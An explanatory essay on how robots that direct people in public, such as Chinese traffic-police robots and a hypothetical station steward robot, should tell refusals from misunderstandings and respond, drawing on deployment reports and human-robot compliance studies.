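# How robots should act when people refuse to follow their directions in public

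## Robots that tell people what to do in public

Robots now direct members of the public at road junctions, in airports and parks, and in a few metro stations. They ask cyclists to move back behind a stop line, tell pedestrians to wait for the green light and remind passengers to queue. Each of these is a direction, meaning speech, a gesture or a signal that a robot uses to tell someone to do or not do something. Police forces and other operators introduced most of these robots to take over work that human officers find repetitive.

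Suppose a railway station has posted a steward robot at the top of a dangerously crowded staircase. The robot announces that the staircase is closed and points to another way down, but a person walks past it. The robot could repeat the announcement, reword it, alert a member of staff, roll into the person's path or let them go. The right response depends on why the person walked on, what would happen if they went down, and what exactly the robot had told them.

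### Informing, requesting, warning and ordering

A robot informs when it states a fact, such as that the platform below is full, and leaves the decision to the passenger. It requests when it asks for something the passenger may decline, such as taking the stairs at the far end. It warns when it names a harm the passenger can still avoid. It orders when it tells the passenger to stop and leaves no room for the passenger's own judgement. An order presupposes that the robot, or whoever it acts for, has some right to decide. Requests, orders and warnings that include what to do are all directions, but information on its own is not.

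Whether a robot is giving information, a request, a warning or an order matters mainly when someone doesn't go along with it. A passenger who hears that the platform is full and goes down anyway has made a choice, perhaps a bad one, but hasn't refused anything, because information can't be refused. A request can be, and a robot that keeps asking after a refusal is no longer really requesting. When someone ignores a warning, the robot should find out whether they have understood the danger. If they have, and the danger is theirs alone, there is a case for leaving them be. That case is much weaker on a staircase, where every extra person adds to the pressure on those below. Someone who refuses an order may be disputing the robot's authority to give it, and repeating the order doesn't settle that dispute.

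These distinctions are less clear in real machines. *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that a traffic robot in Hangzhou, in eastern China, told a rider, "The gentleman in black, your vehicle has gone past the stop line", then asked him to reverse and thanked him for his cooperation. This is phrased as a request, and Chinese reports mostly call such messages *quandao*, roughly "persuading and guiding". But the robot wears a black police cap, and if the rider ignores three reminders, the system sends a file to the police. A rider who knows that has good reason to take the request as an order.

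The Hangzhou message is also an admonishment, a direction to correct something a person is already doing. The rider was already required to stop behind the line before any robot spoke, and the robot only points to a rule that every road user knows. The passenger at the staircase, by contrast, was free to use the stairs until the station closed them, and may learn of the closure only from the robot's announcement. The announcement therefore matters more there, whatever its legal force turns out to be.

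### Where these robots work

Most of the recent deployments are in China. Newsgd reported that Chengdu deployed a group of police robots in June 2025 and that Hangzhou deployed a traffic robot that December. By August 2026, traffic robots were working in more than 20 Chinese cities, according to *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通* (赵 and 何, 2026).

The best-documented examples are the 15 robots that have stood at busy junctions in Hangzhou since 1 May 2026. A local firm, SUPCON Information, makes them. Each is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and moves on wheels, with jointed arms that copy the standard police gestures in time with the traffic lights. Cameras and radar detect riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians crossing on red. These details come from a Reuters story published by AsiaOne as *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus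 the arrest powers* (2026). In the story, SUPCON said there were nearly 50 such robots in about eight cities and expected the number to approach 200 by the end of the year.

SUPCON also said that the Hangzhou robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings and helped to cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify either figure, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not respond to its questions. The police have since counted more than 230,000 reminders in roughly the first four months, 盛 and 李 (2026) reported in mid-September in *更全面了！杭州“钢铁交警”升级，开展交通违法劝导23万余次*. In late June, People's Daily had put the total at just over 25,000. None of these reports explains the steep rise from that figure to 170,000 in eight weeks. The robots may have worked longer hours, or the definition of a warning may have changed.

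The 40% fall deserves more caution than the counts because it comes from the company that makes the robots, and the story mentions no comparison with junctions without robots. Even if the fall is real, riders may have put on helmets because they heard a reminder, because a robot in a police cap was pointing a camera at them, or because human officers were working across the road. A monthly total of violations also doesn't show what share of the people who heard a reminder ignored it, which is the number that matters most here.

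SUPCON says the robots recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy, but The Next Web's *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* notes that nobody has published an independent audit. If one reminder in twenty went to someone who was doing nothing wrong, about 11,500 of the 230,000 reminders would have been mistaken. The true number could be far lower, since "accuracy" can mean several things, but some people who ignore a robot will still be right to do so.

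Other Chinese cities use similar robots. In Shenzhen, a humanoid in standard police uniform has directed traffic at a junction in Longgang District since March 2026, with no human police on site, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026). Shanghai began a pilot in July with two humanoids, which Baoshan district government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* describes as "auxiliary police officers". They address both riders and pedestrians, including people who walk outside the footway. In Jingzhou, a robot named Xiao'an started work outside the old city's east gate on 3 October. People's Daily Online's *Smart traffic police robot directs traffic in Jingzhou, C China's Hubei* (2026) reports that the robot called out to a rider that morning to put on a helmet. The rider was startled at first, then smiled sheepishly and took one out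 of the bicycle basket.

Also in early October, DEEP Robotics tried out its DR02 humanoid, which can climb steps about 25 centimetres high, at Hangzhou junctions and in a wetland park. The robot reminded cyclists and pedestrians of the traffic rules and helped to direct visitors, according to InternetUA's *Помічники поліції. У Китаї гуманоїдні роботи допомагають регулювати рух* (2026), which relies on another outlet's account. Tongxiang, near Hangzhou, has had a traffic robot since 2025. The upgraded version now tells pedestrians who step onto the crossing too early to go back to the waiting area. 魏 and 顾 (2026), in *升级版机器人交警“上岗”世界互联网大会乌镇峰会*, quote a police officer there who says the robot and one officer can now run a junction that used to need two or three.

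Some police forces also want robots to help with enforcement. Shenzhen plans to use them to assist with drink-driving checks and collect evidence of violations. Shanghai's traffic police plan to have robots help with on-site enforcement as a next step, according to 上海发布's *新型交管机器人亮相申城，试点赋能道路交通管理* (2026). People have stronger reasons to resist a drink-driving check than a reminder to wear a helmet.

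Outside China the machines are fewer and mostly do security work. Singapore's police have run two patrol robots at Changi Airport since April 2023. The robots can use lights, a siren and loudspeakers to enforce a cordon until officers arrive (Babajahn, 2023, *Police Patrol Robots in Action*). Singapore also hopes to have a humanoid robot working beside its emergency and security officers by 2028. Kong (2026), in *First humanoid robot targeted to work alongside Home Team officers by 2028*, mentions blast scenes and hazardous materials as its likely tasks, but not crowds. In Seoul, Gangnam District is testing a robot that patrols for illegal smoking, in a set of trials that will end between December 2026 and April 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Robots patrol parks, serve meals in Seoul's wealthy Gangnam District*).

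*The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, a Proof News investigation published by 404 Media, found at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015. At least 13 had ended, including one in the Times Square subway station. The city of Dublin, Ohio, complained that its robot did not meet operational needs, and San Antonio's airport had trouble with badge scanning and navigation. Operators did not give disobedient passers-by as the reason.

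Few of these robots direct people the way the steward at the staircase does. The closest is a small robot that Harbin's metro company was testing in 2024, which reminded passengers to line up and enter the station in an orderly way (China Daily, 2024). The humanoids in Hefei's metro stations, which Euronews (2026) described in February, help passengers with directions and transfers. Because they only give information, a passenger who goes another way hasn't refused an instruction.

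### What the machines do when someone carries on

After a person refuses a direction, a robot can speak again, make a record, call an officer or stand in the way. A response is escalation if it puts more pressure on the person than the first direction did.

All the traffic robots can repeat their reminders, but they differ in when they stop. The Hangzhou robots stop after three. In Handan, in northern China, a police officer told 王 (2026), in *河北邯郸：机器人“交警”上岗了*, that the robot there keeps talking until the person corrects the violation. The person can therefore end the messages only by complying or leaving. Shenzhen's robot starts more forcefully than either, with a sharp whistle and then corrective gestures, so the person hears its loudest signal before having any chance to refuse.

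Hangzhou's system records evidence after the third reminder and sends it to an early warning centre run by the traffic police, where a human decides what to do with it. The police have not said how many of these files led to a penalty. An older robot at the kerb of Jewel Changi Airport in Singapore reportedly photographed and filmed drivers who refused to move on, but the only source for this in Mothership's *Robot traffic enforcer at Jewel Changi Airport patrols streets* (2019) is the caption of a Facebook video. Recording may do some good against helmetless riding, because the rider will ride again and can still be penalised, but on an overcrowded staircase it comes too late to protect anybody.

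Calling an officer is a handover if it passes the unresolved refusal to a human who can decide what happens next. The Changi kerbside robot came close to this when its screen said that an officer was on the way. Members of the public can also reach the police through an emergency function in Hangzhou and a button on the Changi patrol robots, but they have to place the call themselves. A handover also needs somebody close enough to take it, and while Tongxiang has an officer at the same junction as the robot, the Longgang junction in Shenzhen has none.

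None of these reports describes a robot that deliberately blocks a person. The robots have no power of arrest, and The Next Web adds that the Hangzhou robots have no legal power to stop anyone, because Chinese policing law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. A 98-kilogram machine on wheels can still get in someone's way, and it can do harm without anyone intending it. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley rolled over a 16-month-old boy's foot. Its maker, Knightscope, said that the robot had veered to avoid him. Even a parked robot on a staircase takes up width that people coming up may need.

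A robot can also stop insisting. In Tempe, Arizona, a security robot demanded that an onlooker "leave the premises", and a video of the onlooker outwitting the robot spread widely. Adam Pioth, who posted the video and often visited the robots, later noticed that they no longer shouted that he was trespassing. He told Proof News that they would "stop, look at me, and then just keep going really slow". It is unclear whether the company had changed its policy on purpose.

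### Four people on the stairs

Back at the station, four people walk past the steward robot within a minute of one another.

A person who does not follow a robot's direction may not have heard it, which is a common problem on the street. Visitors at one busy Hangzhou junction often could not hear the robot properly or make their questions clear, according to *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位“交警”又有新技能* (骆 and 李, 2026). The police have since fitted the robots with directional, noise-reducing microphones, which help a robot pick up a voice but do not help a passer-by hear the loudspeaker. A refusal is a failure to comply by someone who has noticed and understood the direction and could follow it, so a person who missed the announcement has not refused. They may only need a second announcement or a large sign.

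The next person is a doctor on her way to a passenger who has collapsed on the platform. She understands the robot's direction but goes down anyway, because she judges that reaching the patient matters more than keeping one more person off the stairs. She is very probably right. Three reminders would only distract her, and the patient could die if the robot blocked her path. But the robot would have difficulty identifying her, because anyone can claim to be a doctor and she may not stop to say that she is one.

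A father has lost sight of his small daughter and thinks she went down with the crowd. His reason feels at least as strong to him as the doctor's, but it supports a different response. She may not be down there, and even if she is, going down may not help him find her. Staff with radios and a view of the station's cameras could probably search faster than he can, so he needs the robot to help him reach them quickly. If it only repeats the same sentence, he has little reason to stay.

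The last is a man who has no emergency and heard every word. He objects to taking orders from a machine, and he might well have used the other stairs if a human steward had asked him to. Unlike the other three, he raises the fair point that nobody has told him why a robot should decide where he may walk. A third reminder would give him another order from a machine without explaining why he should follow it.

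A robot following Hangzhou's rule would send the police the same kind of file on all four people, while one following Handan's would keep talking to each of them until they turned back or were out of earshot. A camera above the stairs would show all four crossing the same line, though only three had refused.

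## What counts as a refusal, and whether a robot can recognise one

The camera above the stairs records where people walk. Whether somebody has refused also depends on what they heard, how they understood it and what they were able to do, none of which a camera can show directly.

Non-compliance is a refusal only if the person noticed the direction, understood it and could follow it. Noticing includes realising who the direction is for. When a robot in Hangzhou addressed a rider as "the gentleman in black", he moved back at once, according to People's Daily. But at rush hour several riders in black may be waiting at the same line, and each could hear the direction and assume it was for someone else. Being able to follow a direction includes having time to do so. A passenger who is mid-stride when an announcement starts has not refused by finishing the step.

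The definition of a refusal does not depend on the person's reason. A doctor on her way to a patient and a man who dislikes taking orders from a machine are both refusing, and the term does not imply criticism of either. Their reasons matter when the robot chooses what to do next.

Many refusals are silent, but a spoken one is much easier to recognise. If the doctor calls out that someone has collapsed on the platform, she shows that she heard and understood the robot, and she gives her reason for refusing. A robot should therefore pause after speaking and be able to understand an answer. If it repeats its announcement after two seconds, it talks over the answer, which is likely to be its best evidence of a refusal.

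### Non-compliance that is not refusal

Some people never notice the robot. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes a talking robot head that spent three days in a large working church in the United Kingdom, offering visitors a short survey and answering questions about the building. Many visitors walked by without seeing it. A station is noisier than a church and its passengers are in more of a hurry, so more people will probably miss the steward robot. Repeating the announcement at the same volume will probably fail for the same reason. A raised arm, a light or a large sign has a better chance of being noticed.

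Others hear the robot but don't understand what it wants. They may not speak the language, or the wording may be vague. "Use the other stairs", for example, doesn't help someone who has never been in the station. These people need different words and a clear gesture towards the other staircase.

A person may also understand a direction but be unable to follow it. A woman on crutches may need a lift or help from staff to reach the far end of the concourse. Someone in the middle of a dense crowd may be unable to stop because people are pushing from behind, in which case the robot should direct the people at the back instead.

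Slowness is harder to tell from refusal because the difference only shows with time. In the church, some visitors stood in front of the robot to read the information sign beside it. A passenger who stops at the top of the stairs to read a closure notice looks much like one who is ignoring it, but the robot can tell them apart by waiting a few seconds.

Robots also attract onlookers. Shenzhen Daily reported that pedestrians frequently stop to photograph the city's traffic robot. Blair and colleagues describe visitors who approached the church robot, kept looking at it after it spoke to them, and eventually left without saying anything. Such people are especially hard for a robot to interpret, because designers often treat gaze and closeness as signs that someone wants to interact. Visitors who filmed the robot held a phone in front of their faces, which hid even those signs. Curiosity usually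 passes, so a robot can wait here too, but not for long at the top of a staircase. A small crowd gathered in the church to watch other people talk to the robot, and a similar crowd at the station would block the area the robot was meant to keep clear.

A person may already be doing what the robot asks. In *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe et al., 2024), one visitor to a children's event said the robot had asked them to get in line when they were already in it. In such cases the robot should say nothing, or withdraw the direction if it has already given it.

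### What robots miss when people cooperate

That last case is harder to recognise than it seems. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) followed and filmed knee-high food delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. Most people on the street gave the robots almost no attention but constantly made room for them. Two pedestrians walking side by side moved into single file and squeezed past a lamp post to let a robot by, without speaking or nodding. A robot that counted only replying or stopping completely as a response would have classed both as ignoring it.

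The order of events matters as well. In one of the recordings, a window cleaner saw a delivery robot coming, stopped work and stepped aside to let it through. The robot slowed down instead of passing. The cleaner said "Come on, then", then "hurry up", and tapped it lightly with a foot. If a robot starts recording only at the moment of contact, the footage will show what looks like an abusive kick from someone who had been helping.

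In *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025) examined recordings from the same fieldwork almost frame by frame and found that the robots reacted late. When one pedestrian and a robot were heading straight for each other, the robot braked hard and turned aside only after the pedestrian had walked around it and was no longer in the way. Such a delay does little harm on a pavement, but a robot that admonishes people would, with the same delay, scold them for something they had just stopped doing.

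Cleaning robots at a large European airport failed to respond even when people visibly made room for them. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two models for six hours. One robot drove towards the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. The people in the queue moved apart to let it through, but it stopped and wiggled from side to side. The second person widened the gap further. The robot paused, then turned and went round the queue, and the third person had to get out of its way. A steward robot with this weakness would keep asking passengers to stand back after they had done so.

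At another point a robot stopped in front of a couple and a mother with her child. All four stopped too, because they could not tell whether it was giving way. When they started walking around it, it moved again, and the mother had to pull her child out of the way. A passenger who stands still in front of the steward robot may likewise be waiting to see what it will do, and the robot would then be causing the non-compliance it detects.

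The airport robots also could not work out why people were standing where they were. Outside the toilets, one steered between a couple and their bags, and the couple had to snatch the bags out of its way. Any traveller could guess that people with so much luggage outside a toilet are waiting for someone. Brown and colleagues use the term "scenic intelligibility" for the way a setting makes people's actions understandable. At the station, a woman standing beside two suitcases at the top of the closed stairs is probably waiting for somebody to come up. If the robot detects only that a person is in a closed area, it will tell her to move along.

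None of the delivery or cleaning robots gave directions, and the researchers chose clips that showed particular kinds of trouble, so we cannot tell from their recordings how often a steward robot would misread people. Better software may fix some of the faults, but it needs examples to learn to recognise people's intentions. In 2025, Blair and colleagues knew of no dataset recorded in real public places from a robot's viewpoint that showed whether people intended to interact with the robot.

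A robot can also make the opposite mistake of reading politeness as consent. Pelikan and colleagues warn that "accommodation does not imply acceptance". A passenger who steps around the steward robot and carries on down the stairs has been considerate towards it but has still refused its direction.

### Why people refuse

Once the robot has good grounds to think that someone is refusing, the right response depends on their reason.

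The doctor has the better reason, so the robot should get out of her way and tell staff that she is coming. It cannot check that she is a doctor, but letting an impostor through only adds one person to the stairs, while stopping a real doctor could lead to a death. This argument holds only as long as few people make such claims. If twenty passengers in a row said they were doctors, believing all of them would defeat the purpose of the closure, and a member of staff would have to take over.

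The father needs staff to search for his daughter, so the robot should call them straight away, ask what the girl is wearing and stay with him until somebody answers.

Some people refuse because they doubt that the robot is right. A fifth passenger might look down the staircase, see hardly anyone on it and keep walking. She may have missed the crush around the corner, or the crowd may have cleared since the robot's last update. Her doubt is useful information, so the robot should check the stairs again. If they are still full, it should show her a picture of the lower landing; otherwise, it should drop the direction.

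The man who objects to taking orders from a machine may well accept that the stairs are dangerously full, so showing him a picture of the crowd might not address his objection. The robot can instead name the station manager who made the decision, give the reason in a sentence and offer to fetch a person.

Other passengers understand the robot and have no objection, but prefer the shorter way. It is worth telling them once, plainly, that the danger is to the people below, because people who don't care about a rule may still care about someone getting hurt. If that doesn't change their minds, more talk probably won't either, and the robot should alert staff.

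Hostile people may want to insult or damage the robot more than they want to use the stairs. The robot should stop talking, keep its distance and call staff if anyone is at risk. Its own behaviour may also have provoked them. In the church, a visitor in a group called the robot a sexist name after it ended their conversation for going off topic.

Some reasons fit none of these descriptions. One church visitor happily used ChatGPT at home and at work but did not want other people to see them using AI in public. Another stayed away because they feared the robot would start talking and spoil the quiet. Nobody could have guessed either reason from how the visitors walked past. On the stairs, a hurrying doctor and an indifferent commuter may also move in the same way. The robot therefore needs an opening that suits several reasons, such as: "The stairs are closed because the platform is full.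 Do you need help getting down?" This tells doubters why the stairs are closed and gives the doctor and the father a chance to explain.

### How often the robot is the one at fault

A robot can also be wrong about whether a person broke a rule. If it admonishes someone who was doing nothing wrong, that is a false admonishment. SUPCON's figure of more than 95% accuracy for the Hangzhou robots may not mean that false admonishments are rare, because that depends on what the figure measures.

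Suppose that 1,000 people pass a robot and 2% of them break the rule it watches for. The robot's detector catches 95% of the people who break the rule and clears 95% of those who keep it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rule | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Keeping the rule | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The robot flags 68 people, and only 19 of them, about 28%, are in the wrong. The detector makes few mistakes per person, but law-abiding people are so numerous that a small error rate among them outweighs all the real violations. In general, if a share *p* of people break the rule, and the detector catches a share *s* of them and clears a share *c* of everyone else, the share of flags that are correct is

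*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

If 20% of people broke the rule, the same detector would be correct for 83% of the people it flagged. If only 2% broke it, the detector would have to clear about 99.9% of the people who followed the rule to get 95% of its flags right.

If "95% accuracy" instead means that 95% of the warnings are right, about 8,500 of SUPCON's 170,000 warnings were mistaken. On the assumptions in the table, about 122,500 would be mistaken, but this is not an estimate for Hangzhou because the share of riders there who break the rules is unknown. Accuracy might also mean the share of all passers-by whom the detector judges correctly, but a detector that never flagged anybody would score 98% on that measure in the example. SUPCON's figure does not show which meaning is correct. AsiaOne reported that strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the robots' sensors,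 so accuracy may also vary during the day. At the children's event, 39 of the queue robot's 101 flags were false. A human operator checked the flags before the robot admonished anyone.

With each reminder, people warned by mistake also make up a larger share of those who seem to refuse, and this share grows faster when rule-breakers are more willing to comply. On the more favourable reading, 95 of every 100 people warned broke the rule and five did not. If half of the remaining rule-breakers correct themselves after each reminder, about 12 are left after three reminders. The other five have nothing to correct, so all five are left too if the detector keeps making the same mistake about them. They were 5% of the people warned, but they are now about 30% of those who appear to be refusing. If four in five of the remaining rule-breakers corrected themselves each time, fewer than one would be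 left after three reminders, and nearly nine in ten of the apparent refusals would be the robot's own mistakes.

The calculation assumes that the errors persist. If the detector ran an independent check before each reminder, most of the five would soon drop out. But low sun or an unusual helmet will cause the same camera to make the same error three times in a row, so the three reminders given in Hangzhou before the police receive a file may amount to little more than one check.

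A robot should therefore first consider that an apparent refusal may be its own mistake. Before it puts more pressure on anyone, it should look again, if possible through another camera or with a person's help, and check that its message could be heard. On the staircase the likely errors are different. A camera can easily detect that somebody has crossed the line, but the person may work at the station, a passing train may have drowned out the announcement, or the crowd below may have gone. The robot has only seconds to check before a passenger reaches the crowded part of the stairs. It can look at the landing again while it repeats the announcement, and if the crowd has gone, it should ask staff to reopen the stairs.

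## How often people comply with robots, and why

Before a station puts a robot at the top of its stairs, it needs to know how many people will do what the robot asks. Trials and experiments that recorded each person's response are better evidence than the police figures from Chinese junctions, which don't show this. Compliance rates in these studies range from under 20% to 100%. The 100% comes from a staged fire in which the robot had already led some of the participants the wrong way.

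### Small requests to passers-by

*Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* describes a robot that managed a queue of families waiting for a train ride at a children's event in Japan. It worked for about two and a half hours a day over ten days in April and May 2022. The robot was 1.2 metres tall and wore a hat and uniform like those of a local security company. It stood at the end of the line and showed newcomers where to join. It also admonished people who left a gap in front of them or stood in the queue area without lining up. Of the 2,486 visitors it served, 2,421 joined the line as it directed.

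After the human operator in another room confirmed a flag, the robot drove to within 1.2 metres of the person and said something like "Could you please move forward?" It bowed if they complied and otherwise asked again, stopping after the third attempt.

The operator rejected 39 of the robot's 101 flags, which left 62 admonishments. The researchers later excluded eight of those. In five, the visitors had corrected themselves just before the robot spoke. In two, staff were already dealing with the visitors and the operator had misjudged the situation. In one, the visitors turned out to be innocent once the robot got close. People complied in 52 of the 54 valid cases, mostly at the first admonishment.

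Staff had to step in for the other two. In one, a mother and her two children sat down on the floor near the end of the queue, and the robot asked them three times to line up. The mother seemed to have heard but kept talking to her children. When a staff member walked over, she finished what she was doing and joined the line. She may have been refusing or may just have needed another minute.

The robot and its operator together produced the result of 52 out of 54. If the robot had acted on every flag, only 54 of its 101 admonishments would have gone to people who still had something to correct. Nobody knows how the families would have responded to a robot that was wrong almost half the time.

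The researchers interviewed 87 visitors. The robot had admonished only six of them, and all six had complied. Four said they had realised their mistake, one liked the robot's politeness, and one saw little difference between being admonished by a robot and by a human. The interviewers asked 73 other visitors to imagine an admonishment, and 66 said they would obey. Thirty of those 66 thought it would be much like being admonished by a person. Six said they would obey because other people were watching, in most cases their own children. One mother said the robot would annoy her if she were single.

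More than half of the 73 people also expected to find it easier to accept an admonishment from a robot than from a human, often because a robot has no emotions. But people can easily predict that they will behave well, and the researchers did not get to hear from those who had ignored the robot.

Almost everything about the setting encouraged people to comply. Parents wanted to set an example. Lining up properly took no extra effort and got visitors to the train. Most of the mistakes were unintentional, so people needed only a reminder. Staff were close by, and there was a sign saying that researchers were filming. Security guards in Japan are also unarmed and often help customers, so people are used to cooperating with them. The researchers expect more people to ignore the robot at an event for adults, and they point out that a noticeable share of people ignored earlier admonishing robots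 in public places.

Adults leaving a building in Sydney were less cooperative. On two Sunday afternoons, researchers placed a PR2, a large research robot with two arms, in front of one of the main exits. It stood in the way of the door and the button that opened it, but people had room to walk around it. The robot told people who approached, "This exit is closed, please use the other exit." The other exit was 30 metres away. The researchers had not recruited these people, and nobody told them who had put the robot there.

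In the milder of the two versions tested, the robot held a small sign saying that the exit was closed and turned its head to follow people as it spoke. Of 37 people, 29 (78%) used the other exit. In the more forceful version, the robot had no sign, but it raised its body and spread its arms if somebody kept coming. Of 48 people, 29 (60%) complied.

People rated the arm-spreading robot as more aggressive, but the experiment doesn't establish that intimidation backfires. The robot lost its sign when it gained its arm movements, so either change could have affected the result. With groups this small, a gap this large would also appear by chance about one time in ten.

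The researchers suggest that people who obeyed the robot did so because they trusted it, based partly on the higher safety scores these people gave it. But people rated how safe they felt on a scale where 5 meant "extremely unsafe", so a high score could mean they felt either safe or unsafe.

The researchers were measuring obedience to a false direction. The door that the robot guarded still worked, and all 58 people who complied took a short, harmless detour because the robot had told them something untrue.

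The Sydney exit resembles the closed staircase more than the Japanese queue does, because at both the exit and the staircase a robot asks adults on their way somewhere to take another route. If passengers behaved like the people in Sydney, between 22 and 40 of every 100 would still go down the stairs, and the steward robot could not keep an overcrowded staircase closed on its own. Passengers might comply more often because the steward can give them a true and serious reason, or less often if the other stairs are much more than 30 metres away.

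### Pressing people who want to stop

Researchers at the University of Manitoba in Canada studied whether a robot that repeats itself can change the mind of someone who has already said no. They modelled their experiment on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter pressed people to give what they believed were electric shocks to someone else. The Manitoba researchers used a boring task instead of shocks.

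*Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), by two of the researchers, describes the experiment. Participants renamed image files from ".jpg" to ".png" for up to 80 minutes. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. When somebody tried to stop, the experimenter said, "Please continue. We need more data." If the person insisted, the prods became firmer, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue."

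Half of the participants had a man in a lab coat as their experimenter, and the other half had a Nao, a robot 58 centimetres tall with a child-like voice. 86% of the man's participants worked to the end, compared with 46% of the robot's.

IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* describes an experiment in which people argued with a robot and offered it compromises, but many then kept renaming files as it directed. Some said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken. The researchers had told participants that the robot had highly advanced artificial intelligence, but a hidden operator was choosing its replies. The researchers suspected that some participants attributed the authority to a person rather than the robot, so some who stayed may have been obeying the university.

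Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013, *Placing robots in positions of authority*) concluded that people obeyed the robot in their experiment less than they obeyed a human, but that a robot could still pressure people to continue a tedious and uncomfortable task. In a later series of experiments, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016, *Please Continue, We Need More Data*) similarly found that about half of participants continued under a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. They did not find that the type of robot, or whether people believed it was acting on its own, made a difference. They suggest that the robot's perceived authority may matter more.

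These results show that persistence can work, but the participants had the right to leave. If the robot had accepted their first request to stop, almost no participants would have counted as obedient, but it would have treated them better. The man at the station who objects to taking orders from a machine might also turn back when the robot repeats its direction for the fourth time, though he would probably be angrier.

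### Following a robot that is wrong

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) put a small wheeled robot outside two locked dormitories at Harvard University, where it asked passers-by, "Would you let me in?" A hidden operator controlled the robot. Signs at the doors told residents not to let others follow them inside, and less than a week before the study, students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

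Only 3 of the 16 people who met the robot alone let it in, but 10 of 14 groups did. When the robot carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery, 16 of 21 people alone let it in.

The 13 people who left the plain robot outside may not have done so out of caution. When it stood inside and asked people to let it out, which was much less of a security risk, only 4 of 10 people on their own helped. Many people in the study said they couldn't tell what the plain robot was for. The cookies gave it an apparent purpose. One member of a group did ask the plain robot whether it had a card for the door, but the group let it in after it repeated its request.

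In 15 of the 72 encounters, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 they helped it anyway. That proportion may be misleading, because the interviewers asked people who had helped what concerns they had had, but asked people who hadn't helped why not. Asking about concerns encourages people to list possible dangers, which may be why helpers mentioned bombs more often.

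In another experiment, participants believed they were in danger themselves. Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room, in some cases by an obviously roundabout route. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Schneier (2016) notes in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* that the doorway they had come in by was marked with exit signs. All 26 participants followed the robot, according to Booth and colleagues, although Robinette had expected people to ignore a robot that had guided them badly.

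Several things besides blind faith in the machine could explain this behavior. The smoke was in the corridor that participants had come through, which may have made an unfamiliar exit seem sensible. Several participants said the robot looked legitimate because a lit sign identified it as an emergency guide robot. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues report in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* that only a third noticed the doorway they had entered by. People who overlooked the marked exit were not choosing the robot over it. It is still troubling that the robot's earlier mistakes made no difference, even though participants had seen them.

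In 2022, Washburn and colleagues tested how far people would follow a robot's directions in an ordinary setting. They asked students in a Nevada university library to follow a delivery robot and leave packages where it stopped. One stop was in front of an emergency exit. Nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited there for a minute.

The researchers take this as evidence that people did not place too much trust in the robot. But the robot had only beeped, and participants said they were unsure what it wanted, so the result is weak evidence of what they would have done if the robot had plainly asked them to open the door. When the robot nudged the door instead, all three people who followed it alone decided that it was malfunctioning.

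Another stop was outside a common room that looked private. Of 11 people on their own, 9 left an unlabelled package on the floor outside. When the packages had labels, 3 of 4 went in. These numbers are very small, but as in the Harvard result, people did more for a robot once its errand made sense to them. A robot can therefore get people to comply by appearing to have a good reason, even when it doesn't.

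The library study also found that a robot can distract people from their surroundings. At one stop, only half the participants noticed an emergency exit just outside their field of view. When the robot was more engaging, none reported noticing it. A steward robot that holds a passenger's attention could make them miss the sign for the other stairs.

### What people say when researchers ask them why

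Researchers often treat compliance as a measure of trust. In the fire experiment, the researchers asked participants afterwards whether following the robot meant that they trusted it, which may have suggested the idea to them. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked people why they had complied, which is a more open question.

The study used three hypothetical situations. In the first, a fire alarm sounds and an unfamiliar robot tells you to follow it to the assembly point. In the second, a robot asks for your driving licence or other identification. In the third, a robot says that a cleaning robot has malfunctioned and tells you to unplug its internet cable. The answers therefore show what people thought they would do, not how they acted in a real encounter.

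In an online study of 50 people, 94% said they would follow the robot during a fire, but only 26% would hand over their identification. Many of the reasons for following it had little to do with trust. One person had no idea where else to go and wrote, "my only option is to follow". Another would rather take the chance that the robot belonged to the organisation than the chance of being in a fire.

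In a separate study, some people who watched videos of the robots made up a role for the robot that would justify doing what it said. One assumed the robot asking for identification was there to check that visitors were supposed to be in the building. Another felt ready to listen after thinking of the little robots in Star Wars, which had seemed very intelligent.

Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that following a robot shows trust only if people feel they are taking a risk and have a choice. In a fire they may feel they have no choice, which explains the behaviour of Robinette's participants at least as well as excessive trust does. The argument also applies to a passenger who doesn't know the station and goes where the robot points because nobody else is offering directions. That passenger is unlikely to notice if the robot is wrong, so the station has to make sure the robot's directions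 are right.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The table sets the main results beside what would have happened if people had ignored the robot.

| Setting | What the robot wanted | How many complied | If people had ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue at a children's event | Line up or move forward | 52 of 54 cases | A disorderly queue |
| Building exit, robot with sign | Use the other exit | 29 of 37 people | No harm, as the door worked |
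| Building exit, robot spreading its arms | Use the other exit | 29 of 48 people | No harm, as the door worked |
| File renaming | Keep working | 46% of participants | They would have left, as was their right |
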